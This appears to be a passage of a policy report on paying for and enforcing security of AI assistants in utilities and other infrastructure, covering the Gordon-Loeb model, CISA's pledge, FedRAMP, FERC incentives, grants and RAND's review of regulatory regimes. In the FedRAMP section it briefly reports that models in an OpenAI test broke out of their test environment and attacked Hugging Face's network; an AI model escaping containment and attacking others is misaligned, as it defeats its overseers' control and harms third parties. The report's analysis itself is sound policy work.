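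Clinton reports that the same models, providers and patterns of use appear in all five sectors whose security chiefs took part in the alliance's assessment. This concentration can improve security, because a large developer can afford specialists whom ten small ones could not, and one repair to a shared model protects everyone who uses it. But the large developer's decisions also affect many other people in ways that its own accounts do not record.

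### The Gordon-Loeb model

A simple piece of mathematics shows how large the shortfall could be. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled a company that decides how much to spend on protecting one set of information. Without further spending, the probability of a breach is v, and a breach would cost the company L. If it spends z, the probability falls to S(z, v). The company chooses z to maximise its expected net benefit:

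[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The bracketed term is the reduction in breach probability. Multiplying it by L gives the loss the company expects to avoid, and subtracting the cost, z, gives the net benefit. The company should keep spending until another dollar reduces expected loss by only one dollar.

The answer depends on how quickly money reduces the risk. One of the forms Gordon and Loeb studied gives S = v/(az + 1), where a measures how productive the spending is. Early spending then helps a great deal and later spending less and less. Solving for the best amount gives:

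z* = (√(avL) − 1)/a

In an illustrative case, a utility has v = 0.5 and a = 1 per $1 million of spending, and a breach would cost it $10 million and the public a further $90 million. Counting only its own loss, the utility spends √5 − 1 million dollars, or about $1.24 million. A planner who counted the full $100 million would spend √50 − 1 million dollars, or about $6.07 million.

| | No spending | Utility's own choice | Social optimum |
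|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $0 | $1.24 million | $6.07 million |
| Breach probability | 50% | 22% | 7% |
| Expected loss to the utility | $5 million | $2.24 million | $0.71 million |
| Expected loss to the public | $45 million | $20.12 million | $6.36 million |
| Total expected cost | $50 million | $23.60 million | $13.14 million |

Moving from the utility's choice to the social optimum would cost the utility another $4.83 million, but save it about $1.53 million and the public about $13.76 million. The utility would therefore lose about $3.30 million, and a manager who made the move voluntarily would have to explain that loss to the owners. Even at the optimum, a 7% chance of a breach remains, because reducing that risk further would cost more than it would save.

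Gordon and Loeb also found that, for two broad classes of breach function, the best amount to spend never exceeds vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a guide to the model for practitioners, explains this limit. The utility's expected loss is $5 million, so its limit is $1.84 million, and it spends less than that. A company also should not always spend the most on its most vulnerable systems, since some cost too much to protect. A general agent with access to email, purchasing and plant controls may be an example, and it is cheaper not to connect it than to protect it.

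In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to include other people's losses (externalities) in a paper included in the University of Maryland report *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*. They showed that counting these losses raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of their expected value. In the example, that limit is $16.6 million and the actual increase is $4.83 million. The result supports requiring companies to spend more, but only up to a point. A rule that made this utility spend $20 million would waste money even with the public's losses included.

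### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the company knows v, a and L. For language models in plants, the agencies and Dragos have described no confirmed attack from which to estimate them. The size of the gap in the table depends on the chosen figures. If public losses were $5 million instead of $90 million, the best amount to spend would be only about $1.74 million, close to what the utility would choose on its own.

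The model assumes that attackers do not react to defenses, but real ones do, as the adaptive tests of the PIGuard filter showed. A security purchase can therefore look productive until an attacker studies it. The model also treats every dollar of security spending alike, though paying for a filter buys very different protection from paying to remove a permission. Finally, the model includes only one company, whereas the pump assistant involves three, and the integrator may be able to prevent a loss most cheaply while the operator suffers it.

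In the model, the company can also always find the money. A small water utility may know that another million dollars of security spending would pay for itself and still not have the million. From outside, this looks like the same underinvestment, but it needs a different remedy, because making the utility bear the public's losses would give it a stronger reason to spend without providing the money.

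Some of the factors the model omits could lead companies to spend more than it predicts. Gordon and Loeb assume a company that cares only about average outcomes, but managers who fear bankruptcy or dismissal may pay extra to avoid a disaster. The omissions don't refute the basic argument, which requires only that some of the loss falls on others and that more spending would reduce it.

### Whether reputation closes the gap

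Defenders of the market reply that companies already have strong reasons to invest, because a breach brings bad publicity, customers leave, and large buyers demand better products. The model can include these pressures in L, which already covers lost customers, so the dispute is about their size. If bad publicity doubled the utility's own loss to $20 million, the utility would spend $2.16 million and leave a 16% chance of a breach. It would spend $6.07 million only if its own loss reached $100 million.

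The Council of Economic Advisers found that companies lost an average of about 0.8% of their market value in the week after news of a cyberattack or data breach. The average loss was $498 million, but the median was only $15 million, so a few very large losses account for most of the total.

Unlike those companies, a city water department has no share price to protect, and its customers cannot switch to another supplier. A patient in an ambulance does not compare hospitals' security records. Reputation should matter more to developers and integrators, who compete for business, although an operator that has built its procedures around one product will find it expensive to change.

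Damage to its reputation can push a company to improve security, as happened at Snowflake, which stores other companies' data. In 2024 thieves took data from many of its customers through accounts protected only by passwords. Snowflake then announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025, as CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* records. The harm was public and easy to trace to one missing safeguard, and the company changed its product, but only after the thefts. Waiting for an attack before fixing a weakness is a poor way to protect a water supply.

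The record is weaker across the industry. CISA's vulnerability review found that 41.5% of the entries in its catalogue of known exploited flaws belong to types that have been on an annual list of the 25 worst weaknesses nearly every year since 2019. Three of today's ten most common types would have counted as "unforgivable" under a standard the research organisation MITRE set out in 2007. Some of this persistence may be reasonable, since rewriting a large old program in a safer language can take years. Injection flaws are harder to excuse because programmers have long had a cheap remedy for them.

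Share prices measure the harm to owners, and the catalogue records which flaws attackers use. Together they suggest that typical breaches have not hurt software makers enough for them to stop making well-known mistakes. Neither source tracks a company's security budget before and after a breach, so they cannot show how much any company's spending changed.

### The Secure by Design pledge

The fullest test of voluntary commitments is the pledge that CISA launched in May 2024, when CISA announced 68 signatories. Under CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, makers of business software promise a good-faith effort over one year towards seven goals:

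- wider use of multi-factor authentication, which asks for more than a password
- fewer default passwords
- fewer flaws of whole classes, such as SQL injection
- more customers installing security patches
- a published policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws
- fuller and faster public records of vulnerabilities
- better evidence for customers who need to investigate an intrusion

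Each company that signs the pledge decides which products to start with and how to measure its progress. The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA "does not enforce nor verify adherence". Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA originally planned firmer commitments, but industry executives pushed back.

After six months, the pledge had 248 signatories. Jack Cable, who helped run the programme, told The Record that about 15 reports showed concrete, measurable progress (*CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*). This was halfway to the first deadline, so the low count did not prove failure, and Cable was pleased with the detail in the reports. CISA had decided not to remove companies that did nothing because it reasoned that a missing report would expose them. It also planned to have a civil-society group judge progress independently. Bugcrowd, a signatory that sells security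 testing, complained of a "troubling accountability gap".

CISA's page of progress reports named ten companies in 2025, when the first signatories' year ended, though other companies published reports elsewhere. Meanwhile, CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* grew to 267 names. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) put the total at 367 in July 2026 and noted that signatories have no common audit format or scoring method. Bright Defense sells vendor reviews, so it benefits if buyers want more evidence than a signature.

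Some of the reported work was substantial. Microsoft said in April 2025 that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on high-priority security work for 11 months, but it had started that programme in November 2023, before the pledge existed. The pledge has no comparison group, and the companies most willing to sign may be those that planned to improve anyway. Cable claimed only that the pledge let companies make incremental improvements faster than before.

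The pledge also lost its leaders when Cable left at the end of the Biden administration and Zabierek and Lord resigned in April 2025. CISA's acting director said at the time that the agency's approach would "evolve". CISA still referred to the initiative in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* in December 2025, and repeated the initiative's main advice in its August 2026 review. Help Net Security concluded that years of voluntary pledges had "underdelivered" and noted that CISA's review did not address why.

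Even with perfect compliance, the pledge would have only partly addressed the security problems of language models. Its logging goal would help a utility investigate its pump assistant, but none of the seven goals covers prompt injection, data poisoning or an agent's permissions. The pledge also excludes physical products such as internet-connected devices. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 267 signatories.

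### The open letter of August 2026

Both companies did sign an open letter that OpenAI published on 27 August 2026. International Business Times' *Big Tech Is Again Sounding the Alarm on AI* (2026) counted 116 signatories, including Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD. They warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The letter is mainly about attackers who use AI against ordinary systems, but the signatories also urged organisations to raise their security standards for what they "buy, build, and deploy".

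The signatories say every organisation should fix its most dangerous weaknesses. Security and technology companies should also test their products against the newest models and make defensive tools that infrastructure operators can use. The signatories want governments to coordinate defence and help pay for it, and AI developers to give defenders access to their best models, along with "significant funding, training, and hands-on support".

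Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) pointed out that the signatories set no deadlines and made no commitments or specific investments. A text signed by more than a hundred companies, many of them rivals, will probably be vague, and some signatories already had their own defence programmes. But unlike the pledge, the warning gives outsiders nothing to check a year later.

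Some signatories also have a commercial interest in the warning. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) reports that most of the security vendors on the list already sell AI products for defence. John Gallagher of Viakoo, which sells security for industrial equipment, told the outlet that a developer who releases stronger models while predicting disaster looks "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". Gallagher accepted the technical warning but thought the signatories were too hopeful about repairs. He called the pace of fixing known flaws in plants "glacial", because staff must negotiate a time to stop the equipment and a machine that fails to restart can be very expensive.

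The letter's request for public money is its strongest evidence that companies may spend too little on security. CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense* reports that the signatories want governments to fund cyber defence for essential services that lack resources. Many signatories sell to such services and would receive some of that money. Even so, they could hardly make the request if they believed that reputation and customer demand already paid for enough security.

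## Procurement, cost recovery and grants as rewards for secure design

If a company spends too little on security because other people receive most of the benefit, a government can reward it for spending more. To qualify, the company must meet a security baseline and prove that it does, usually to an outside assessor. It then receives a reward, such as a contract, a higher regulated price or a grant, which it loses if it later falls below the baseline.

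Suppose a state agrees to pay part of the cost of the better pump assistant once an auditor confirms that no model with access to tools reads incoming email. The design passes and the state pays. Six months later, the integrator adds a feature that lets the main model read the inbox directly. Unless someone checks again and can stop the money, the state is paying for a design that no longer exists. Repeat checks and the power to stop payment matter more for language models than for most security products, because an integrator can change a model's connections in an afternoon.

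Companies choose whether to apply for a reward, and the first to apply will often be those that already meet the baseline, so paying them adds no security. The reward may also go to the wrong company, since the operator usually collects it while the developer and integrator make most of the design decisions. Taxpayers or the operator's customers have to fund it.

### The Internet Security Alliance's proposal

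In the summer of 2026, on behalf of the Internet Security Alliance, Clinton proposed a reward plan called the "AI Social Contract", which has three conditions. First, companies must meet a qualifying standard, which Clinton calls a "cyber strike zone", based on a certified risk assessment or sector rules. Second, the reward must suit the industry. Preference in government purchasing might work for defence contractors, lighter regulation for utilities, and faster patents or permits for others. Third, the reward must be worth enough money to change what companies do.

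Clinton lists many possible rewards. The government would buy only AI systems and services that follow recognised security practices. Companies that adopt such practices would get liability protection, government-backed insurance, and legal protection for sharing attack data. Public money would pay for research and training. Smaller operators would get cost-sharing, tax incentives and grants, because their gap "is about capital, not will".

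In exchange, company boards would follow six principles for overseeing cyber risk from a handbook that the Alliance wrote with the National Association of Corporate Directors. Clinton reports that PwC, MIT and the World Economic Forum assessed these practices and found them cost-effective. Companies would also accept some operational duties, including secure-by-design development of models. Regulators could write these duties into rules only if the rules passed a cost-benefit test, and the rules would expire if they stopped passing it.

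The Alliance represents companies that would receive the rewards, and it helped write the standard for earning them. The three conditions may still be right, and they are useful for judging the tools below. The standard is the weak part. Under the principles, management should have a framework that covers testing and the risks of other companies' models, but an assessor who checks how a board oversees risk could easily miss a shared maintenance account that can change every pump. Clinton does ask for "secure-by-design baselines" in government purchasing, but doesn't name one.

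### How much money is enough

Clinton does not quantify the third condition. For a sense of scale, the utility in the Gordon-Loeb example spends $1.24 million when the social optimum is $6.07 million.

Suppose the government pays a share s of every dollar the utility spends. The utility then weighs its expected loss against only its own part of the bill, and its best amount becomes:

z* = (√(avL/(1 − s)) − 1)/a

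With the example's figures in millions of dollars, the expression under the square root is 5/(1 − s). The utility will choose to spend $6.07 million only if this expression equals 50, so 1 − s must be 0.1. A subsidy on its own would therefore have to cover 90% of each extra dollar.

| Government's share | Utility's total security budget | Breach probability | Cost to government |
|---|---|---|---|
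| None | $1.24 million | 22% | None |
| 50% | $2.16 million | 16% | $1.08 million |
| 70% | $3.08 million | 12% | $2.16 million |
| 90% | $6.07 million | 7% | $5.46 million |

The required subsidy rate equals the public's share of the total loss (here $90 million of $100 million), and the same rule holds if spending reduces risk in other ways. If the public stood to lose only $5 million and the utility still stood to lose $10 million, a subsidy of one third would be enough. Other policies can also lower the required rate. If the law made the utility compensate the public for $40 million of its $90 million loss, a 50% subsidy would produce the same spending.

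About $1.11 million of the $5.46 million would replace money the utility was going to spend anyway. The government could cut its cost to $4.35 million by subsidising only spending above $1.24 million. But it would need to know how much the utility would have spent without help, and the utility has a strong incentive to understate that amount.

A fixed payment for meeting a baseline could be cheaper still. Moving to the optimum leaves the utility about $3.3 million worse off, so any larger payment would persuade it, provided the payment is made only if the utility carries out the full programme. This saving depends on an auditor who can tell the full programme from a partial one.

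### Government purchasing

Governments can also reward security through what they buy. The main US example is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the White House budget office created in 2011 for cloud services and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. It now covers hosted language models. Federal agencies are supposed to use only services that have passed its security review, and once one agency has approved a service, others can reuse that review.

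GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the usual route for a provider:

1. The provider finds a federal agency willing to sponsor it and hires an accredited assessment firm.
2. It writes a security plan. The firm tests the service against FedRAMP's requirements, and the provider lists how it will fix what the firm found.
3. The agency reviews the results and decides whether to accept the risk.
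4. FedRAMP reviews the package and lists the service in a public marketplace. Periodic reassessments follow.

This has all four parts of a reward. The benefit can be large, but so can the cost of earning it. Eight providers estimated their costs to GAO at between $300,000 and $3.7 million, though they did not all count the same expenses. Most of the agencies' estimates for sponsoring a service were between $69,000 and $400,000.

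FedRAMP authorisation has also been slow. FedRAMP (2025) reported that in late 2024 final authorisation was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and that only a little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. A new provider that managed to find a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years. FedRAMP then moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog, cleared it, and cut its final review to under 30 days.

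A reward for passing a security review is worth less if agencies buy from companies that haven't passed. In 2019, GAO found that 15 of 24 agencies did not always use FedRAMP, and that one of them used 90 unauthorised cloud services. Nine agencies still reported using such services in late 2022. GAO partly blamed the Office of Management and Budget, which had not monitored agencies properly.

#### A certificate that FedRAMP could not refuse

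A March 2026 ProPublica investigation found that FedRAMP authorised GCC High, a Microsoft cloud suite for sensitive government data, without the proof of security its reviewers had requested. From 2020 they asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers, but they never got the detail they wanted, even for email, the first service they asked about. In 2024 a new team managed to examine two of the suite's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised the suite that December, with a warning to agencies about unknown risks.

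The reviewers reasoned that a refusal would disrupt the agencies already using the product. FedRAMP's rules had let agencies deploy it during the review, so Microsoft had most of the benefit before it had supplied proof of the product's security.

Microsoft says that it gave FedRAMP comprehensive documentation and that it stands by its products. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two assessment firms hired and paid by Microsoft had privately admitted that they could not get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet.

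FedRAMP now has about two dozen staff and a $10 million budget, its lowest in a decade. GSA told ProPublica that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. Many agencies lack the staff to make that decision.

#### The fast track for AI

In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began prioritizing conversational AI services for federal workers. To qualify, a service must keep customers' data separate and offer business features such as single sign-on and controls on each user's access. It must also be on a federal purchasing list, have either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers, and be able to pass within two months under "20x", a new assessment process that relies more on automated evidence. None of the criteria mentions prompt injection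 or limits on what an agent can do.

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and the company's API, through which other software uses its models, had been authorised at Moderate, the middle of three levels. FedRAMP has since replaced the term "authorisation" with "certification" and the levels with classes A to D. According to its change log, FedRAMP granted the first full 20x certification at Class C in November 2026, after two rounds of pilots.

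The certificate covers the cloud service, whichever model runs on it. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reports that federal customers got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models under the existing certificate one day after their public release on 9 July. Reusing the certificate makes sense for server security, because a new model does not change the servers. But a new model may respond differently to a hidden instruction, and one day is too short to learn much about that. A purchasing rule for pump assistants would need to cover permissions and connections, which an auditor can check again whenever they change.

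OpenAI appears to have kept its FedRAMP certificate after a serious security failure involving the same models. During an OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol and other models broke out of their test environment and attacked the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 23 July FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said of companies that approach security in this way, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". In August Nextgov/FCW still described the models as available to all staff at the health department. FedRAMP may have had no grounds to act, because the attack began in a test environment outside the certified service. This means a developer can keep its certificate after a serious security failure elsewhere in the company.

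FedRAMP does have milder sanctions. In July 2026 it added a public "In Remediation" status to its marketplace and a marker for providers under a corrective action plan.

#### Whether the benefit reaches a water utility

Purchasing has a clear advantage over cost recovery and grants because it offers the reward directly to the developer. It also leads companies to spend money that they mostly would not have spent otherwise, since few would pay for a FedRAMP assessment without a federal customer in mind. It is less clear how much of this spending improves security. FedRAMP admitted that its old requirements pushed providers into building government versions that were "less effective, lower quality, and more expensive" than the commercial ones. Nearly every service it authorised in the 2023 and 2024 financial years was a government version.

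A water utility that buys the commercial version may therefore get none of the benefit. FedRAMP's newer rules are meant to certify ordinary commercial products, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* still describes a separate version that lacks some features of the commercial one. Governments can also extend the requirement to organizations they hire or fund. The Pentagon, for instance, requires its contractors' cloud products to meet FedRAMP standards. A state could do the same for the water utilities it funds, although the utilities would then pay the higher prices.

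Providers pay for the assessment at first and presumably recover the money from their federal customers, which means from taxpayers.

### Cost recovery by regulated utilities

Many electric utilities charge prices that a regulator sets to cover their costs. When such a utility builds a substation, its customers repay the cost over many years, plus a return, which is the owners' profit. When it pays for staff training or a software subscription, it normally recovers only the cost. Much security spending falls into this second category, so the owners earn no profit on it.

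In 2021 Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, to offer utilities incentives to invest in cybersecurity. FERC's Order No. 893, *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2023), lets a utility treat eligible security expenses as an asset, recover them over up to five years, and earn a return on the part not yet recovered.

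A grid company that spends $2 million on monitoring and training would normally collect $2 million from customers. Under the order, assuming an allowed return of 10%, it could instead collect $400,000 a year for five years, plus 10% of the outstanding balance each year. That return would total $600,000, some of which only compensates the company for waiting for the money.

In its 2022 draft, FERC had also proposed an extra 2 percentage points of return on security investments, worth at most $40,000 in the first year on a $2 million investment. FERC dropped the extra return from the final rule, concluding that deferred recovery alone gave enough encouragement without raising customers' costs too much. It refused a request from consumer advocates and public power companies to limit deferred recovery to half of eligible spending.

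The people who would pay objected to both deferral and the extra return. Ohio's consumer advocate argued that deferral costs customers more over time than paying the expense in one year. FERC replied that customers gain from paying later, and that a higher price can be reasonable if it buys security. Michigan's regulator supported deferral but said that the financial risk of an attack was already a much stronger incentive than 2 extra percentage points of return on a small investment. Other commenters who opposed the extra points noted that Dominion Energy Virginia had won state approval in 2019, before FERC offered any incentive, to spend $910.3 million over ten years on physical and cyber security and telecommunications.

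FERC's rules try to avoid paying utilities for work they already planned to do. The spending must be voluntary, which excludes anything a law or reliability standard already requires. It must also be new, which generally means that it began no more than three months before the application, and the utility must attest that it does not duplicate earlier work. Early compliance also qualifies, so a utility that upgrades in January for a standard that becomes mandatory in July can earn the incentive for those six months.

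By September 2024, nearly 15 months after the order took effect, no utility had applied. Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven't FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024), a law firm's analysis, offers several likely reasons:

- The return on a few million dollars of spending is small.
- FERC pre-approved only two kinds of investment: a federal programme for sharing threat information, and monitoring inside a utility's own network.
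- Anyone can protest an application, and the legal fees of a dispute could exceed the reward.
- Companies that sell power at market prices would first have to adopt the complex accounts that go with regulated prices.

The transmission company ITC warned FERC that the benefit of the proposed extra return would often be too small to justify the paperwork. ITC and the utility AEP instead wanted extra return on all of a company's transmission assets, and AEP suggested that half a percentage point would be enough. On $1 billion of assets, that is up to $5 million a year, which is large enough to interest a utility. Customers would pay the same amount regardless of how much the security work cost.

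As far as the 2024 record shows, FERC received no applications under its rule, so the rule paid for nothing, including spending that would have happened anyway. The lack of applications doesn't show which of the reasons mattered most. A larger reward might also have failed if the main obstacle was the risk of a legal fight.

The order might reward a grid company for buying a secure AI assistant, but the company would have to use the case-by-case route and prove that the investment materially improves security. It might succeed, since FERC accepts specific recommendations from CISA as evidence and CISA's 2025 guidance on AI in plants contains many. A subscription to the assistant could qualify, although software bought outright generally could not. The developer and integrator would gain only if the utility then demanded a better product. The order does not cover water utilities, hospitals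 or, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC approves rate incentives for cybersecurity investments* (2023), most "non-public" electric utilities, a category that consists mainly of utilities owned by cities and cooperatives.

### Grants and tax relief

Grants help most directly where an operator, such as a small city water department, lacks the money. The 2021 infrastructure law created the main US programme, the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, and gave it $1 billion to distribute over four years. Split evenly among the fifty states, that is $5 million per state per year, less than the best amount for the single utility in the example above.

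The programme's future has been uncertain since its authority lapsed at the end of September 2025. StateTech's *Congress revives state and local cyber grants funding remains unclear* (2025) reports that Congress extended it in November, but only to 30 January 2026 and with no money for new grants. On 17 November the House passed the PILLAR Act, which would renew the programme through 2033, according to the National Association of Counties' *Congress Considers Bills to Reauthorize State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program*. PolicyRisk's *State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program Reauthorization Act* describes a simpler Senate bill that would have provided $300 million for one year. In early December 2025 Congress had enacted neither bill, and the Senate's would have extended the programme only until 30 September 2026.

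The Senate bill would have let the federal government pay up to 60% or 70% of a project, depending on the type of grant. At 70%, the utility in the table spends $3.08 million, about half the social optimum. A city that has to find the other 30% is less likely to buy something it does not need, but the poorest utilities may be unable to raise that much. A city that had already budgeted for the work can also use the grant in place of its own money and spend that money on something else.

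Small operators also need people who can apply for grants. A water utility with one IT manager has to write the application, buy the product and run it after the grant ends. Grants suit one-off work, such as replacing a shared account or building a limit check, but they are a poor way to pay the engineer who reviews the assistant's proposals every morning, particularly when Congress renews the programme for a few months at a time. The House bill would help a little by requiring CISA to tell rural and smaller communities about its free security services, according to Western Water's *Cybersecurity grants for states and tribes move through Congress* (2025). A state could go further and hire one specialist to run the auditor's checks for twenty utilities.

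Since the grants go to governments, a privately owned water company or hospital cannot count on them. Developers and integrators receive the money only through sales, and unless the grant sets a security baseline, they receive it as readily for a weak product as for a good one. The House bill would have GAO review how a sample of grant recipients adopt AI, but the review would come too late to guide what those recipients buy.

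Tax relief would reach private companies, including developers, with less paperwork than a grant. However, an ordinary tax credit gives nothing to a city department or non-profit hospital that owes no income tax, and nothing this year to a start-up integrator with no profits. An extra deduction saves a company only its tax rate on each dollar deducted, far below the 90% in the example. A credit large enough to matter would encourage companies to relabel ordinary IT spending as security. Lawmakers could make a credit payable in cash to organisations that owe no tax, but it would then be a grant administered by the tax office.

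## Binding security requirements and how compliance is checked

A reward for secure design changes nothing if no company applies for it, as happened with FERC's incentive. A binding requirement also covers companies that would never volunteer, and the government doesn't have to pay them to comply. But it does need a rule that suits many different plants, a way to detect violations, and a penalty that deters them.

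### Three ways to write a rule

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, distinguish three main types of security requirement. A prescriptive rule names the safeguard and how to implement it. An outcome-based rule names a result and leaves the method to the company. A risk-informed rule demands more of companies that face greater threats or could cause greater harm. For the water utility's pump assistant, they might look like this:

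| Type | Example | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | No model that reads incoming email may have any tools | Traces the email's path and lists the model's tools | Can rule out a better design that nobody has thought of yet |
| Outcome-based | No email may change a pump setting without an engineer's decision | Judges whether the integrator's evidence proves this | Competent auditors may disagree |
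| Risk-informed | The more people a wrong setting could harm, the more safeguards the assistant needs | Judges the utility's risk assessment, then its safeguards | The utility must be able to assess the risk |

Prescriptive rules are the easiest to check, but they do harm if the regulator picks the wrong safeguard. A rule requiring every assistant to scan incoming text for prompt injections would have led utilities to buy filters like PIGuard, which adaptive attacks often bypassed.

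Outcome-based rules avoid that mistake, provided the outcome is achievable. The requirement "The assistant must resist prompt injection" can't be met, but the rule in the table can, because it only limits what an attack can do.

Risk-informed rules make sense because an assistant that only searches manuals needs less protection than one that proposes settings for a plant serving half a million people. But these rules require someone to analyze the risks, and Mitch and colleagues report that smaller American health care providers struggled with the risk assessments that health-data law requires because they lacked in-house expertise.

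Regimes often mix these types of rule. The payment-card industry's standard is detailed, but a company may substitute another safeguard if it can show that the substitute achieves the same objective. For pump assistants, a reasonable mix would be fixed rules on permissions and logging for every product that handles plant data, and an outcome-based rule for any product that could affect a pump.

### RAND's comparison of American regimes

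Mitch and colleagues studied regimes that already impose security standards on American companies, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and defence contracting. They report seven case studies but list eight, and they leave FedRAMP out of a later comparison. They also reviewed the literature and held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety research, partly funded the study.

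They found four elements in every regime, though not always in good working order:

- a leading body with enough legal authority, staff and expertise
- security requirements that companies can understand
- a way to verify compliance
- enforcement through penalties, the loss of a benefit or bad publicity

Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more gaps in security remained.

The study covers developers of the most advanced models and focuses mainly on the theft, misuse or tampering of those models. It does not examine the effects of a utility connecting a model to its email inbox. The researchers interviewed relatively few current employees of AI labs, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part during a change of administration. They also found too little public data on regulated companies' security to establish which regimes work best. Their cases are therefore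 better evidence of how regimes fail than of how many attacks those regimes prevent.

### Where four regimes fell short

#### The electricity grid

In 1965 a power failure in Ontario cut off electricity to more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States. The industry responded by creating the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Its standards were voluntary for decades, and some companies never fully followed them. After the largest blackout in the grid's history, in 2003, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made the standards mandatory and gave NERC the power it had requested to penalise violators.

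Industry still drafts the standards, and the federal government approves and enforces them. This keeps engineers' knowledge in the standards but may make the rules less strict. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 GAO review that found the grid's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices a leading standards organisation recommended.

The grid standards classify equipment by its effect on the grid, whatever software it runs. NERC's most important category covers computers whose failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. As of 2025, the standards had no requirements specific to AI. A language model that could operate a breaker would fall under them like any other program with that access, while an assistant that answers questions on the office network would mostly fall outside them. An assistant that advises a control-room engineer is harder to classify, because its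 bad advice can affect the grid only through the engineer's actions. None of the standards requires a company to separate trusted from untrusted text.

#### Health data

The US health-data rules, known as HIPAA after the 1996 act, cover more than a million health care providers, insurers and related organisations. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30%, while data breaches and complaints rose substantially. At one point there were only 60 investigators, or about one for every 17,000 organisations. In 2024 the health department's inspector general found that the department's audits were too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records.

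The requirements and the legal authority were in place, but the department did not have the staff to check compliance, so a hospital could break these rules for years without being investigated.

#### Payment cards

Card companies developed their own security standard after widespread fraud. It has 12 requirements, and automated tools do part of the checking by scanning a company's systems from outside for known weaknesses. When independent researchers tested such tools, some did not consistently detect known weaknesses. As a result, companies with serious unresolved flaws sometimes received certificates.

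An automatic test for prompt injection would be less reliable still, because attackers adapt. Automatic checks are better suited to the pump assistant's permissions.

#### Chemical plants

More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical facility. The federal rules for these facilities applied only to those with certain quantities of dangerous chemicals. The rules set 18 outcomes, such as deterring theft and securing computer systems, and government inspectors helped each facility write a plan to achieve them. In principle, this combined the risk-informed and outcome-based approaches well.

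The Department of Homeland Security did not review or update its cybersecurity guidance for the sites for more than a decade, and some facilities found that the guidance no longer applied to them. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so CISA could no longer enforce its rules.

### How often to check and how hard to punish

The cheapest way to check compliance is to ask companies whether they comply. In HIPAA's early years, the health department relied mainly on companies' assessments of themselves. When it began to audit a sample, it found widespread violations, including many organisations that lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon also relied on contractors to vouch for their own cybersecurity. Its auditors found in 2019 that some did not even use multi-factor authentication, and the Pentagon now requires many contractors to hire an outside assessor. Outside assessors have a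 conflict of interest when the company they assess also pays them, as the GCC High case suggests.

The Gordon-Loeb example shows how checks and penalties depend on each other. There, the socially best budget leaves the utility about $3.3 million worse off. Suppose a rule requires that budget, inspectors catch a violator with probability p, and the fine is F. A utility that cares only about money will comply if the expected fine is larger than the cost of complying:

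pF > $3.3 million

If inspectors catch every violator, a fine slightly above $3.3 million is enough to deter violations. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed $33 million, and if they catch one in a hundred, $330 million. No regulator is likely to demand such large fines from a city water department, whose customers would end up paying. Frequent checks are a more realistic way to make the rule work, but they have to be cheap.

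The utility's systems could send the regulator a weekly list of the pump assistant's permissions, and a program could flag any new ones. Inspectors could then visit a random sample of plants unannounced and test whether the limit check rejects forbidden settings. Nuclear regulators already combine reporting with inspection, using the reports that plants must file to decide which plants to inspect more closely.

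Mitch and colleagues found that most regimes first give a company time to fix the problem under an agreed plan, and keep penalties for serious, repeated or wilful violations. The threat of enforcement must still be credible. A regulator cannot shut down a water supply because of a bad software account, but it can order the utility to switch off the assistant. That threat is credible only if the plant can run without the assistant, which is another reason to require a tested manual fallback.

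### RAND's four options for AI developers

Mitch and colleagues propose four ways to improve security at companies that develop advanced models, and rate each on three criteria:

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Spares industry a burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
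| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

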